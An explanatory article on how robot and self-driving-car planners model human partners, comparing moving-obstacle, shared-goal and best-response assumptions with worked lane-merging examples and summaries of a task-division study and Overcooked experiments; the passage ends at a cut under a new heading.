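# Why a robot's planner can do worse when it ignores the human's own plans, and what an accurate model of the other driver adds

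## What can a planner assume about the other driver?

A robot that works around people, such as a self-driving car or an arm that hands someone a mug, has to choose its movements before it knows what the people will do. Its planner makes this choice by searching for a sequence of future actions that maximizes the total reward over time. The reward is a number that engineers define to rise with what they want, such as progress toward a destination, and fall with what they don't want, such as closeness to another car. Some papers minimize costs instead, which is equivalent. Near people, a planner also needs a human model, which is a rule for predicting what the person will do.

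### A lane that ends

Suppose a robot car is in a highway lane that is about to end, and a human is driving just behind it in the next lane. The robot car can merge ahead of the human or drop back and merge behind. Merging ahead goes well if the human slows a little and badly if the human holds speed, and the planner has to start one of the two merges before it is clear what the human will do.

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes a merge from recorded highway traffic in which the merging car was ahead but much slower. Both drivers adjusted their speed, the merging driver by accelerating and the highway driver by braking. Once it was clear who would go first, the highway driver stopped braking and the merging driver kept accelerating.

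A planner looks ahead over a limited period called its horizon. The lane-change simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) used a horizon of one second, divided into ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot car carries out only the first action of each plan, observes where both cars are, and computes a new one-second plan. Control engineers call this form of replanning model predictive control. It updates the planner's information about where the human's car is but doesn't change the model of the human. If the rule for predicting the human is wrong, the next plan starts from the right positions but repeats the same error in predicting what the human will do next.

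### Interaction as a game

The roboticist Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes the situation down as a game with two players, the robot R and the human H. The state $x$ holds everything relevant about the world and both players. On the highway that means the positions, speeds and headings of the two cars and where the lanes run. At each time step $t$ the robot takes an action $u_R^t$ and the human takes an action $u_H^t$, here some steering and some acceleration, and together these produce the next state:

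$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

Each player has a reward at each step, and adding it up over the horizon $T$ gives the totals that matter. With $u_R$ and $u_H$ standing for whole sequences of actions, they are

$$R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t), \qquad R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t).$$

Each driver's reward depends on both drivers' actions, so neither the robot car nor the human can work out their best plan without knowing the other's. The rewards also have parameters, $\theta_R$ for the robot and $\theta_H$ for the human, which set, for example, how much a driver cares about speed compared with keeping a distance. Neither driver necessarily knows the other's parameters.

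The table gives made-up rewards for the merging scene with two possible human drivers. The patient driver dislikes close calls, while the hurried driver would rather force the robot car to abort its merge than lose a few seconds.

| Robot car | Human | Robot's reward | Patient driver's reward | Hurried driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| merges ahead | eases off | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| merges ahead | holds speed | −20 | −5 | 5 |
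| drops behind | eases off | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| drops behind | holds speed | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A standard solution in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. A planner could therefore predict the human by solving the game and assuming that the human has solved it too. Dragan gives three reasons not to do this.

One objection to solving the full game is the computation required. Dragan calls the game intractable, and a car has to finish its calculation in a fraction of a second. This objection has weakened somewhat since 2017. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) describes a solver that finds candidate local equilibria, where no driver gains from a small change of plan, by repeatedly solving a simpler approximate game around its current guess. *Driving is a Game* (2025) builds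 a planner on repeated rounds of best responses. Neither solves the general game, in which the players are also unsure of each other's rewards.

Dragan's next objection is that the game will have many equilibria when the two rewards differ, a problem that faster computers don't solve. With the patient driver, the table has two. In one, the robot car merges and the human eases off; in the other, the robot car drops behind and the human holds speed. In both, neither driver would do better by changing only their own choice. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* also reports multiple equilibria in realistic games. They correspond to different passing orders, and which one the solver reaches depends partly on its starting guess. This is tolerable in a simulator because it controls every car, but a robot car controls only itself. If its planner predicts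 that the human will ease off while the human expects the robot car to drop behind, both cars go for the same gap. The equilibria also depend heavily on the rewards. With the hurried driver, the only equilibrium is the one where the robot car drops behind. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that small changes in reward weights can flip the predicted behavior from yielding to aggressive merging.

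Dragan's last reason is that people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. The survey describes a more modest alternative called level-k reasoning. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, such as keeping the current speed, and a level-1 driver responds as well as possible to level-0 drivers. Each higher level responds in the same way to the level below it, and there are usually only a few levels.

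*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) also provides direct evidence of how people merge. Nine pairs of people each drove two simulated cars toward a point where their roads joined, 110 times per pair. They had a gas pedal and a brake but no steering, and were told to keep their starting speed and avoid a collision. Their speed traces were straight lines with sharp corners, rather than the curves that continuously optimizing a reward of the usual kind would have produced. The drivers picked an acceleration, kept it until something prompted a new decision, and then picked another. The researchers take this as a sign that people look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. The set-up was artificial, with a view from above, neither driver having right of way and the same opponent every time, so it doesn't settle how people merge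 on a real highway, though it does make it hard to believe that they are computing equilibria.

### Three ways to simplify the game

A planner that doesn't solve the game needs a way to predict the human's actions, $u_H$, with less computation. Most of the debate about planning around people is over three models of the human.

The moving-obstacle assumption fixes the human's path in advance. The planner makes a forecast $\hat{u}_H$ and then chooses the best plan around it:

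$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x^0, u_R, \hat{u}_H)$$

Sun and colleagues mention forecasts that range from "the person keeps their current speed" to a learned model of how humans drive. In all of them, $\hat{u}_H$ doesn't depend on $u_R$, so the predicted human does the same thing whatever the robot car does. In the table, a planner that expects the human to hold speed scores merging at −20 and dropping behind at 4, so it drops behind. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, called this independence the common assumption in the autonomous driving industry. The approach is attractive because a car that keeps out of other drivers' way rarely hits them. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, agree that it is physically safe but say it makes cars defensive and hard for other drivers to read.

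The shared-goal assumption goes to the other extreme. It sets $R_H = R_R$, so that the human is on the robot's team, and the planner picks both players' actions at once:

$$(u_R^*, u_H^*) = \arg\max_{u_R,\, u_H} R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

The result is a joint plan, and the robot carries out its own half. Finding this plan is much easier than solving a game because there is only one reward to maximize. In Dragan's words, the person becomes "some additional degrees of freedom that the robot can actuate". In the table, the planner looks for the largest number in the robot's column, which is 10, so the robot car starts to merge and expects the human to ease off. Dragan notes that real people depart from the joint plan almost at once, because they want something else, don't know the robot's goal, or aren't perfect optimizers. The shared-goal assumption therefore depends heavily on replanning.

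The two assumptions lead to opposite plans in this scene, but $R_H$ appears in neither formula. The moving-obstacle assumption gives the human a path but no goal, and the shared-goal assumption gives the human the robot's goal. If the hurried driver replaced the patient one, the moving-obstacle planner would still drop behind and the shared-goal planner would still merge. What the driver wants can affect the robot car's plan only once it changes the position or speed of the human's car.

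The best-response model puts $R_H$ back in. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, introduced it for cars as an alternative to predicting other drivers and keeping clear of them. The human takes the robot's plan as given and does the best they can for themselves:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

The planner then chooses its own plan with that reaction already included:

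$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

In $u_H^*(u_R)$, the human's predicted action depends on the robot's action $u_R$, so the robot car has influence over what the person does next. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. In the table, the patient driver's best response to a merge is to ease off (6 rather than −5), which gives the robot 10, so the planner merges. The hurried driver's best response is to hold speed (5 rather than 2), which would give the robot −20, so the planner drops behind. This is the only one of the three human models under which the plan depends on who is in the other car.

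Dragan acknowledges that the best-response model requires the human to know what the robot will do and the robot to know the human's reward. Siebinga and colleagues, in their paper on the merging model, object that the human in it reacts to the robot car but never tries to affect it, whereas real drivers influence each other and signal with their speed and position. The calculation is also slower, because the planner has to solve the human's planning problem as part of its own. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that planning with a best-response model took about four times as long as planning with the simplest model it tested.

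### Drivers who don't always pick the best option

As written, the best-response model leaves no room for error. If easing off is worth 6 to the human and holding speed is worth 5.9, the model predicts easing off with certainty. Nobody believes this about people, and the planner's estimate of the human's reward is rough anyway. The usual repair is the noisily rational choice rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones:

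$$P(u_H \mid x^0, u_R, \theta_H) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand sides still have to be scaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one. Dragan uses the rule without $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) apply a version of the rule to single movements and call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. When $\beta$ is near zero, the person chooses almost at random. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches the strict best response. With the table's numbers and $\beta = 0.5$, the patient driver eases off for a merging robot car 99.6 percent of the time and the hurried driver 18 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the figures are 75 and 43 percent, so the two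 drivers become hard to tell apart.

The rule is also useful in reverse. If a person's goal makes some actions more likely than others, then each action is evidence about the goal, and Bayes' rule says how much. Let $b(\theta_H)$ be the planner's current belief, that is, the probability it gives to each possible set of reward parameters. After it observes the action $u_H$, the new belief is

$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(u_H \mid x^0, u_R, \theta_H).$$

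Suppose the planner starts at even odds between the patient and the hurried driver, with $\beta = 0.5$. Merging is then worth about −2.3 on average, less than the 4 for dropping behind. The robot car edges toward the line and the human slows down, which raises the probability that this is the patient driver from 50 to about 85 percent. If the same choice comes up again a moment later, merging is worth about 6.1 on average and is now the better plan. If the human had held speed instead, the probability of the patient driver would have fallen to about half a percent.

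Lu and colleagues consider a version with a shopper in a grocery store. The possible goals are the locations of the items, and the shopper's reward falls with effort and with the squared distance to the item. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to every pairing of an item with a value of $\beta$ (0.1, 0.5 or 1.5) and updates these probabilities at every step. Including $\beta$ in the belief is a sensible precaution, because when the shopper stops to look at a phone or wanders in a way that fits none of the goals, low values of $\beta$ become more probable and the prediction spreads out, so the robot leaves more room.

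All of this needs a reward function. For drivers, it usually comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a person's reward from their observed behavior.

The simulator experiment also fits poorly with the noisily rational rule. Siebinga and colleagues state that drivers who optimized noisily from moment to moment would not produce the recorded speed traces. The rule may still be adequate for the coarser choice between easing off and holding speed. Even there, who went first depended mostly on the cars' positions and speeds, and it varied from pair to pair only when neither car had a clear advantage. Information about the individual driver's reward would therefore help a planner most in these close cases, which may well include a human-driven car just behind in the next lane.

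## Why does a planner that expects the human to share its goal keep replanning, and what does that cost?

A planner that assumes the human shares its goal keeps replanning because the human keeps doing things its joint plan didn't predict, and replanning doesn't correct the model of the human behind those predictions. How much this hurts performance depends on what the robot gives up while it waits for the human to act as predicted, and in some tasks it gives up almost nothing.

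### The same prediction from a new position

When the human departs from the joint plan, the planner solves the same problem again from the new state. It still assumes that the human shares the robot's reward $R_R$, so if the human departed because they want something else, the new plan gives them another action they have no reason to take. The difference between the predicted and observed actions is evidence that the human model is wrong, but the planner uses the observation only to update the state.

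Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, call this method coupled planning with replanning. They show how it can fail in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions, put the finished soup in dishes and deliver it. In their example, the human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the team would do best if the human turned around and added the onion while the AI cook delivered the soup, but the human seems to be going for a dish. The planner expects optimal play, so it predicts that the human will turn around and sends the AI cook toward the dishes too. After another step, the human is even closer to the dishes, and the planner still makes the same prediction.

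### Why people depart from the joint plan

The human in the kitchen shares the AI cook's goal but may still not follow the joint plan. How long the planner repeats its error depends on which of Dragan's three causes led the human to depart from the plan.

If the human's reward differs from the robot's, it usually stays different for the whole encounter. The hurried driver will probably be just as unwilling to ease off a second later, so the planner will be wrong again.

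The problem can be shorter-lived when the human driver just doesn't know the robot's goal. A driver who is happy to let the robot car in may hold speed because the car seems to be dropping back. Once the car moves toward the lane line, the misunderstanding may clear up without any change to the planner's model of the driver.

When a person optimizes imperfectly, replanning deals well with a momentary slip, such as braking a little late, because the slip is weak evidence about their next action. It deals less well with a habit, because the planner keeps making the same wrong prediction. Dragan gives the example of a person who takes a mug with whichever grip is most comfortable at that moment and then has to regrasp it to put it on a shelf. If the person always chooses grips this way, a planner that expects them to think ahead will be wrong at every handover. Carroll and colleagues noticed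 a similar habit in their simulated human partner, which moved much more slowly than their joint planner expected.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) adds a cause missing from Dragan's list. In the paper, an agent computes a joint plan, carries out its own half and uses the other half to predict what its partner will do. According to the paper, a single predicted path is right only if the partner acts optimally and their preferences clearly rank the possible behaviors. If two ways of doing the task are equally good, a perfectly rational partner with the same goal may choose the one the planner didn't. The paper's remedy is to compare the partner's behavior with a varied set of good plans.

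### Three chances to merge

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how much the repeated error can reduce the robot's reward. The robot car is in the lane that is about to end, next to a human driver, and has three decision times left. Each time, it can drop behind the human for a reward of 6, or wait one step for a gap, which subtracts 2. During each wait, the human opens a gap with probability $p$, independently of the other waits, and merging ahead then earns 10. After three failed waits, the lane has ended and the merge earns 0.

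The planner assumes the human shares the robot's goal and will therefore certainly open a gap, because that is best for the robot. It sets $p = 1$ and values waiting at $10 - 2 = 8$, which is more than 6, so the car waits. If no gap opens, the planner observes the new positions and replans. The 2 already lost is the same for either choice, so the planner again compares 8 with 6, and the car waits again. At the last decision time the planner still predicts 8 for waiting, although no gap opened the first two times and a third failure would leave the car with nothing.

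What the car really earns depends on the true $p$. A gap during the first wait brings 8 in total, during the second 6 and during the third 4, while three failures bring −6. On average that is

$$8p + 6p(1-p) + 4p(1-p)^2 - 6(1-p)^3.$$

With $p = 0.2$, all three waits fail about half the time, and the average is exactly 0. A planner that knew $p$ would have dropped behind at once and earned 6.

Waiting is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the car waits once and then drops behind if no gap has opened. It earns 8 with probability $p$ and $6 - 2 = 4$ otherwise, for an average of $4 + 4p$. This beats 6 only when $p$ is above 0.5. On the final wait, the car can no longer drop behind if no gap opens, so waiting is worth $10p - 2$, which exceeds 6 only when $p$ is above 0.8.

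| True $p$ | Shared-goal planner earns | Planner that knows $p$ earns | What the planner that knows $p$ does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | drops behind at once |
| 0.4 | 3.92 | 6 | drops behind at once |
| 0.7 | 6.95 | 7.04 | waits up to twice, then drops behind |
| 0.9 | 7.77 | 7.77 | waits up to three times |

An inaccurate model of the human lowers the robot's reward only when it changes what the robot does. The shared-goal planner is wrong about the human in every row, but at $p = 0.7$ the mistake lowers its reward by less than a tenth of a point. At $p = 0.9$ the mistake doesn't lower its reward at all, because the best plan for a human who usually makes room is the same as for one who always does.

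In this example, the shared-goal planner replans after every step but never revises its model of the driver. Suppose another planner also replans after every step, but starts at even odds between a driver with $p = 0.9$ and one with $p = 0.2$, and updates those odds with Bayes' rule. Its average $p$ is 0.55, so it waits once. If no gap opens, the probability of the cooperative driver falls from 50 to 11 percent, and the car drops behind. With the uncooperative driver, this planner earns 4.8 on average, while the shared-goal planner earns 0. With the cooperative driver, it earns 7.6, slightly less than the shared-goal planner's 7.77. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) prove a general result of this kind for a planner that they test on lane merging. They show that the expected loss from not knowing the human's true type has an upper limit that depends on the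 remaining uncertainty and the error in solving the planning problem.

### When the error is expensive

The wrong expectation makes the planner do worse in this example because waiting uses up reward, the chance to merge runs out, and the human doesn't start behaving as predicted. Changing these three features one at a time, with $p$ kept at 0.2, shows how much each matters.

If waiting carries no penalty but the lane still ends after three failures, the shared-goal planner earns 4.88 on average. A planner given $p$ would wait twice, drop behind before the last chance and earn 7.44 on average. The deadline alone accounts for the difference of about two and a half points.

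If the lane never ends but each wait still carries a penalty of 2, the car needs five waits on average to get its gap. The penalties then average 10, which cancels the reward of 10 for getting the gap, so removing the deadline gains the car nothing. If the penalty were below 0.8 per wait and there were no deadline, waiting for as long as it takes would be better than dropping behind, and even a planner with a badly wrong model would be right to keep waiting.

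Real merges have both a penalty for delay and a deadline. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020), the merging car traveled 18.4 meters during merges beside courteous drivers. Beside drivers the paper calls rude, it traveled 27.5 meters and sometimes almost stopped. Merges beside rude drivers also happened more often near the end of the ramp, where merging drivers tended to force their way in even when the surrounding traffic didn't make it safe. A value of 0 for running out of road may therefore be too high. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) built a deadline into a test with small robot cars. Only one of two traffic cars would yield, and the merging car had to find it within about 15 meters. A planner that didn't probe the other cars could merge only if it was already beside the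 one that would yield.

Wrongly expecting a human to play perfectly is cautious when the human is an opponent but optimistic when the human is a partner. Carroll and colleagues compare two small games in which an AI player makes this mistake. In the competitive game, the AI player chooses a move that should get it 3 against a perfect opponent, but it gets 7 because the human blunders. In the cooperative game, it aims for the outcome worth 8 but gets 1, the worst possible result, because the human makes the wrong move.

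Merging is partly competitive, but a joint plan is optimistic in the same way as the plan in the cooperative game. A moving-obstacle planner that expects the human to hold speed makes the opposite mistake. In the merging example, it always drops behind and earns 6, at most 2 less than it could have earned. The shared-goal planner can lose as much as 12 if the human never opens a gap. These losses depend on the numbers in the example, but a failed merge at the end of a lane is usually worse than a missed chance to go first.

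### When replanning is enough

Dragan calls the shared-goal assumption "very useful so long as the robot" replans at every time step, even though the robot's first guess about the person is usually wrong. The evidence comes from a task in which the person and the robot did have the same goal. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes the planner used in that task and notes that the team does as well as it can whenever the person follows the joint plan. A cautious planner gives up some of that performance.

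*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that does not model people but offers a useful comparison. It is designed for problems in which actions have uncertain results, and it replaces each uncertain action with versions whose results are certain. It makes a plan with this simplified model, follows it until something unexpected happens, and then replans with the same model. One variant assumes that each action will have its most likely result. A later variant lets the planner pick whichever possible result helps it most, much as a shared-goal planner assumes that the person will do whatever helps it most. The simpler variant won the 2004 international competition for planning with uncertain results, which surprised its creators.

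Two versions of one competition problem show when this works. In both, a car has to reach a destination and may get a flat tire on the way. In one version, the driver can always call for a spare, at a price, and both variants of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the other, a flat tire with no spare at hand ends the trip, and both variants reached the goal in only 7 of 30. Another competitor reached the goal every time in this second version, but doing so required choosing the route that had spare tires. Nothing in FF-Replan favored that route, because its model didn't account for the risk of a flat.

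In a travel problem from the same competition, the final step of each action had a very small chance of success, and the planner had to keep trying until it worked. The optimistic variant expected every attempt to succeed. It was nearly always wrong, but it reached the goal in all 30 trials. The variant that assumed the most likely result failed every time, because the goal was unreachable under its model. When a failed attempt does little harm and the planner can retry without limit, an unfounded optimistic assumption can work better than a more realistic one.

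Even when a planner can recover from its mistakes, they can still add many actions. On a block-stacking problem with no dead ends in the 2006 competition, the optimistic variant needed 73 actions on average in its successful trials, while a rival that solved every trial needed 37. *POrTAL* (2025) gives a household example. A robot is looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table, which it passes on the way. FF-Replan will generally go straight to the desk and then backtrack if the cup isn't there, although checking the table in passing would have taken almost no extra effort.

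A robot car that misjudges another driver's speed on an open road can correct its own speed a moment later, so assuming a shared goal may do no harm there. But when the car's lane is ending, its next plan may come too late to correct the mistake.

### Replanning often and predicting well

Even a planner with an excellent human model still needs to replan after every action, because people remain partly unpredictable. The best-response planner that Dragan describes does this too.

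Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, separate the two issues mathematically. They study a robot whose model of the world is somewhat wrong and which replans every $m$ steps. Its regret is the extra cost it pays compared with a planner that has perfect knowledge, and they show that this grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{m\,\big(L^{(m)}\big)^2\, C^*\, E} \;+\; m\,\big(L^{(m)}\big)^2 E.$$

Here $C^*$ is the cost under perfect knowledge, $E$ is the total prediction error, and $L^{(m)}$ measures how much a small error can grow over $m$ steps. That growth can be exponential in $m$, so replanning at every step ($m = 1$) gives a much tighter limit. But the limit still depends on $E$, which keeps growing if the model keeps making the same mistake, however often the robot replans.

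The result is an upper limit on the cost, so the actual cost may be much lower. It also assumes that errors are small enough to keep the robot close to the best possible path, and a planner that is wrong about which car will go first is probably no longer near that path. The formula is therefore evidence that replanning can correct small errors, but it gives little assurance that replanning will work in a merge that depends on the human giving way.

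A robot can replan less often when its predictions are accurate. Cheng and colleagues tested a robot arm on opening doors and rearranging T-shaped blocks, and had it replan only when its observations differed too much from its predictions. It succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when it replanned at every step, and its planner used the model over 80 percent less often.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, found something similar with simulated partners in a cooking game. They gave several language-model agents the same estimate of what the partner was doing and varied only the rule for when to replan. In one kitchen, with partners that preferred plating and washing, an agent that replanned when the partner contradicted its estimate scored 1,533 with two replans per episode. Agents using three other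 rules replanned between 43 and 169 times per episode and scored between 1,480 and 1,510. The differences in score are small compared with the variation between episodes. With partners that preferred chopping and cooking, an agent that replanned every ten steps scored 515, while the one that replanned when contradicted scored 337.

In the same study, an older agent without the new replanning rule had the reverse of the shared-goal planner's problem, because it often had the right idea about its partner but didn't act on it. It identified the partner's current task correctly 78 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the new agent in the same kitchen. Yet in 41 percent of the decisions where its estimate was right, it chose or continued a task that didn't fit with the partner's, compared with 20 percent for the new agent, which replanned on contradictions.

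Frequent replanning can do harm by itself in one known way. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, using five-step plans. The training objective counted only how close the block would be to its target after the fifth step. When the controller carried out whole plans, it succeeded in 88 percent of trials. When it replanned after every step, success fell to 52 percent, because each new plan moved the deadline back and the controller kept approaching the target without arriving. Giving it four times as many actions didn't help. Bansal and colleagues call this horizon-reset procrastination. When they changed the objective to reward arriving on time, the controller succeeded in 94 percent of trials while still replanning at every step.

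## What happened when shared-goal planners were paired with people?

In an online game about dividing up tasks, a robot that assumed a shared goal worked well with people as long as it kept replanning. In a cooking game, a planner that made the same assumption did badly with a program that imitated people, even though it replanned at every step. Wrong predictions did more harm in the cooking game than in the task game.

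### Dividing up tasks

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes the task game. Each participant guided a figure around a flat map on a screen, while a robot moved around the same map at the same speed. Each map had five or six tasks. Either player could finish some of them alone by getting there, but others needed both players at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The team had to finish everything as quickly as possible, and participants earned small bonuses for fast times, so the person and the robot had the same goal. They could not talk to each other. The participant clicked on a task, watched the figure travel there and then clicked on the next one.

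The researchers tested three kinds of robot. Each computed the joint plan that would finish the tasks soonest and carried out its own part. The fixed robot planned once, at the start, and changed its plan only when it no longer made sense, for example because the person had already finished one of the robot's tasks. The reactive robot computed a new joint plan every time the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way to a task, and its new plan treated that task as the person's next one. All three assumed that the person would act optimally from then on.

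For half the participants, the predictive robot received the destination as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it inferred the destination from the figure's movement using Bayes' rule and the noisily rational choice rule, so a step toward a task raised the probability that the task was the destination. The researchers made the figure travel in curves because a straight path would have revealed the destination almost at once. The robot's best guess was wrong about 27 percent of the time, ranging from 15 to 41 percent across maps.

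The researchers recruited 234 people and analyzed the games of 196, after dropping 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an error in the experiment. Everyone played 15 maps with each kind of robot.

| Robot | Finishing time | Both went for the same task | Average rating on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | slowest | 18.1% of the time | lowest |
| Reactive | 0.52 s faster than fixed | 14.6% | 0.72 points above fixed |
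| Predictive, inferring the destination | 0.47 s faster than reactive | 8.6% | 0.91 points above reactive |
| Predictive, knowing the destination | 0.69 s faster than reactive | 1.5% | 1.44 points above reactive |

The robot that had to infer the destination saved about two-thirds as much time as the robot that knew it, despite inferring the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. The curved paths may be part of the reason, because they misled the robot mostly at the start of a movement, when it could still turn around without losing much time.

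Every nine rounds, the participants picked the robot they most liked working with. They preferred the predictive robot to the reactive one and the reactive one to the fixed one, and the predictive robot's lead grew as they played. In the final rankings, it made no significant difference whether the predictive robot was given the destination or inferred it.

The researchers had not expected such a strong assumption about people to work this well. They compare the robot to a machine under model predictive control, which can run on a rough model of its own mechanics because each replanning step corrects the last error. They also suggest two other reasons, which they did not test. First, people may also think about both players' moves, in which case they expect roughly a joint plan from the robot. Second, the robot always switches to the best joint plan still available, so the person is always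 "given a new chance" to play well. The same repeated optimism keeps a merging car waiting for a gap, but it does little harm here because a person who picks an odd task still finishes a task, and the team can divide up the rest.

The experiment is better evidence for replanning early than for the shared-goal assumption. None of the robots had a more realistic model of how people order their tasks, so the experiment couldn't compare the assumption with an alternative. The predictive robot even dropped the assumption for the person's next task, which it inferred from the person's movement instead of the joint plan. That change saved about as much time as the change from the fixed robot to the reactive one. The researchers think a more refined model of human decisions could do better still. They also chose maps on which their simulations predicted a clear difference between the reactive and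 predictive robots, in either direction, so the time saved on ordinary maps could differ.

### A planner in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues used two small games to show why they expected the assumption of perfect play to fail in cooperative tasks. In the competitive game, a perfect opponent picks the worst result for the AI player, so a human mistake could only raise the AI's score, from 3 to 7. In the cooperative game, a perfect partner picks the best result for the team, so a human mistake could only lower the team's score, from 8 to 1. This may be why programs trained only against AI players beat human experts at Go, and why such training is riskier for a program that has to help people.

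The researchers tested this in their version of Overcooked. A soup takes three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, each posing a different problem. One is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another a counter separates them so that neither can make and deliver a soup alone.

To create a stand-in for a human cook, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing and got 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a neural network on each half to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called behavior cloning. The AI cooks could use one network as their model of the human, while the other stood in for the human in the tests. An AI cook's model of its partner could therefore be decent but still somewhat wrong, as it would be with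 a real person.

The shared-goal planner in this experiment, the coupled planner, needed so much computation that the researchers could run it in only two of the five kitchens. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than the AI cooks that had learned by trial and error. Its score fell with the imitation human, far below what was possible with that partner. Much of the loss seemed to come from the partner's slower movements.

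Carroll and colleagues then gave a planner a model of its partner. The planner did much better when that model was the exact network that controlled the other cook. When the model was instead the network trained on the other half of the recordings, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

The loops occur because the researchers made both cooks deterministic to keep the calculations manageable, so the same situation always led to the same action. Suppose the AI cook waits because its model predicts that its partner is about to step aside, but the partner stays put. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, so both cooks do the same thing again. A little randomness in either cook would probably have broken many of these loops, and real people don't stand still forever. The result therefore exaggerates how much a slightly wrong human model hurts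 performance. But the experiment supports planning with a human model only when the model is exactly right, which it never is with real people.

### Sixty people and three trained cooks

The planners never cooked with real people. For their study with 60 participants, Carroll and colleagues used three AI cooks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. One learned by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. Another learned in a population of three agents that played with one another. The third learned mostly with the behavior-cloned human model.

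An agent trained by self-play ends up with something like the shared-goal assumption, because it gets used to a partner that plays the way it does. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play cooks usually expected everyone to go around in one direction. When a person came the other way, the AI cook kept bumping into them until the person gave in. In another kitchen, the self-play cooks used only the top pot, and stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

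Each participant played in all five kitchens with one type of AI cook. Scores differed significantly by type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). The cook that had trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play cook (p = 0.01) and the population-trained cook (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens, and in the other two kitchens it scored about the same as the better of the other cooks.

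These figures leave out 41 games, some because the recordings were incomplete and many because the person mostly watched the AI cook or got in its way, perhaps to see what it would do. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over the population-trained cook was still significant (p < 0.01), but the advantage over the self-play cook narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). One reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens. Another worried that people might have improved from one kitchen to the next, since the order was always the same. The fixed order makes it harder to compare kitchens, but it can't explain why one AI cook did better than the others, because all three groups had the same order.

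The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people adapted. In the cramped kitchen, for example, a self-play cook always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. The imitation human used in simulation couldn't learn during a game, so the coupled planner might have done better with real people than its simulation results suggest.

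Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for their results. The behavior-cloned partner acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have improved because it trained in more varied situations, not because its partner resembled a human. They thought this unlikely because training in a population should also add variety, and it didn't help. This is weak evidence, since the population had only three agents. Their better argument is that a planner can work out what to do in any situation, familiar or not, and the coupled planner still did badly with the imitation human. They conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and suggested testing this with a single agent that learns to cook in arbitrary kitchens.

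### Why the results differ

One experiment found that earlier replanning helps and the other that a better human model helps. These findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. In the task game, every robot had nearly the same model of the person, but the robots differed in how soon they replanned. In the kitchen, the planner that assumed a shared goal already replanned at every step, and it was compared with planners that modeled the partner differently.

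The tasks also differed in the consequences of a wrong prediction. On the maps, the players didn't block each other, and a mistake usually led to a short detour. Two cooks in a narrow kitchen can bring each other to a halt, and they have to make a soup's steps happen in the right order. The game also ends after a set time, so every wasted step lowers the score.

The robots also used different information. The best robot in the task game watched where the person was heading and used that in its plan, while the coupled planner used its partner's movements only to update positions. In Carroll and colleagues' example of a person obviously on the way to fetch a dish, the predictive robot's method would probably have identified the dish as the destination within a step or two.

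### Planning for a short-sighted partner

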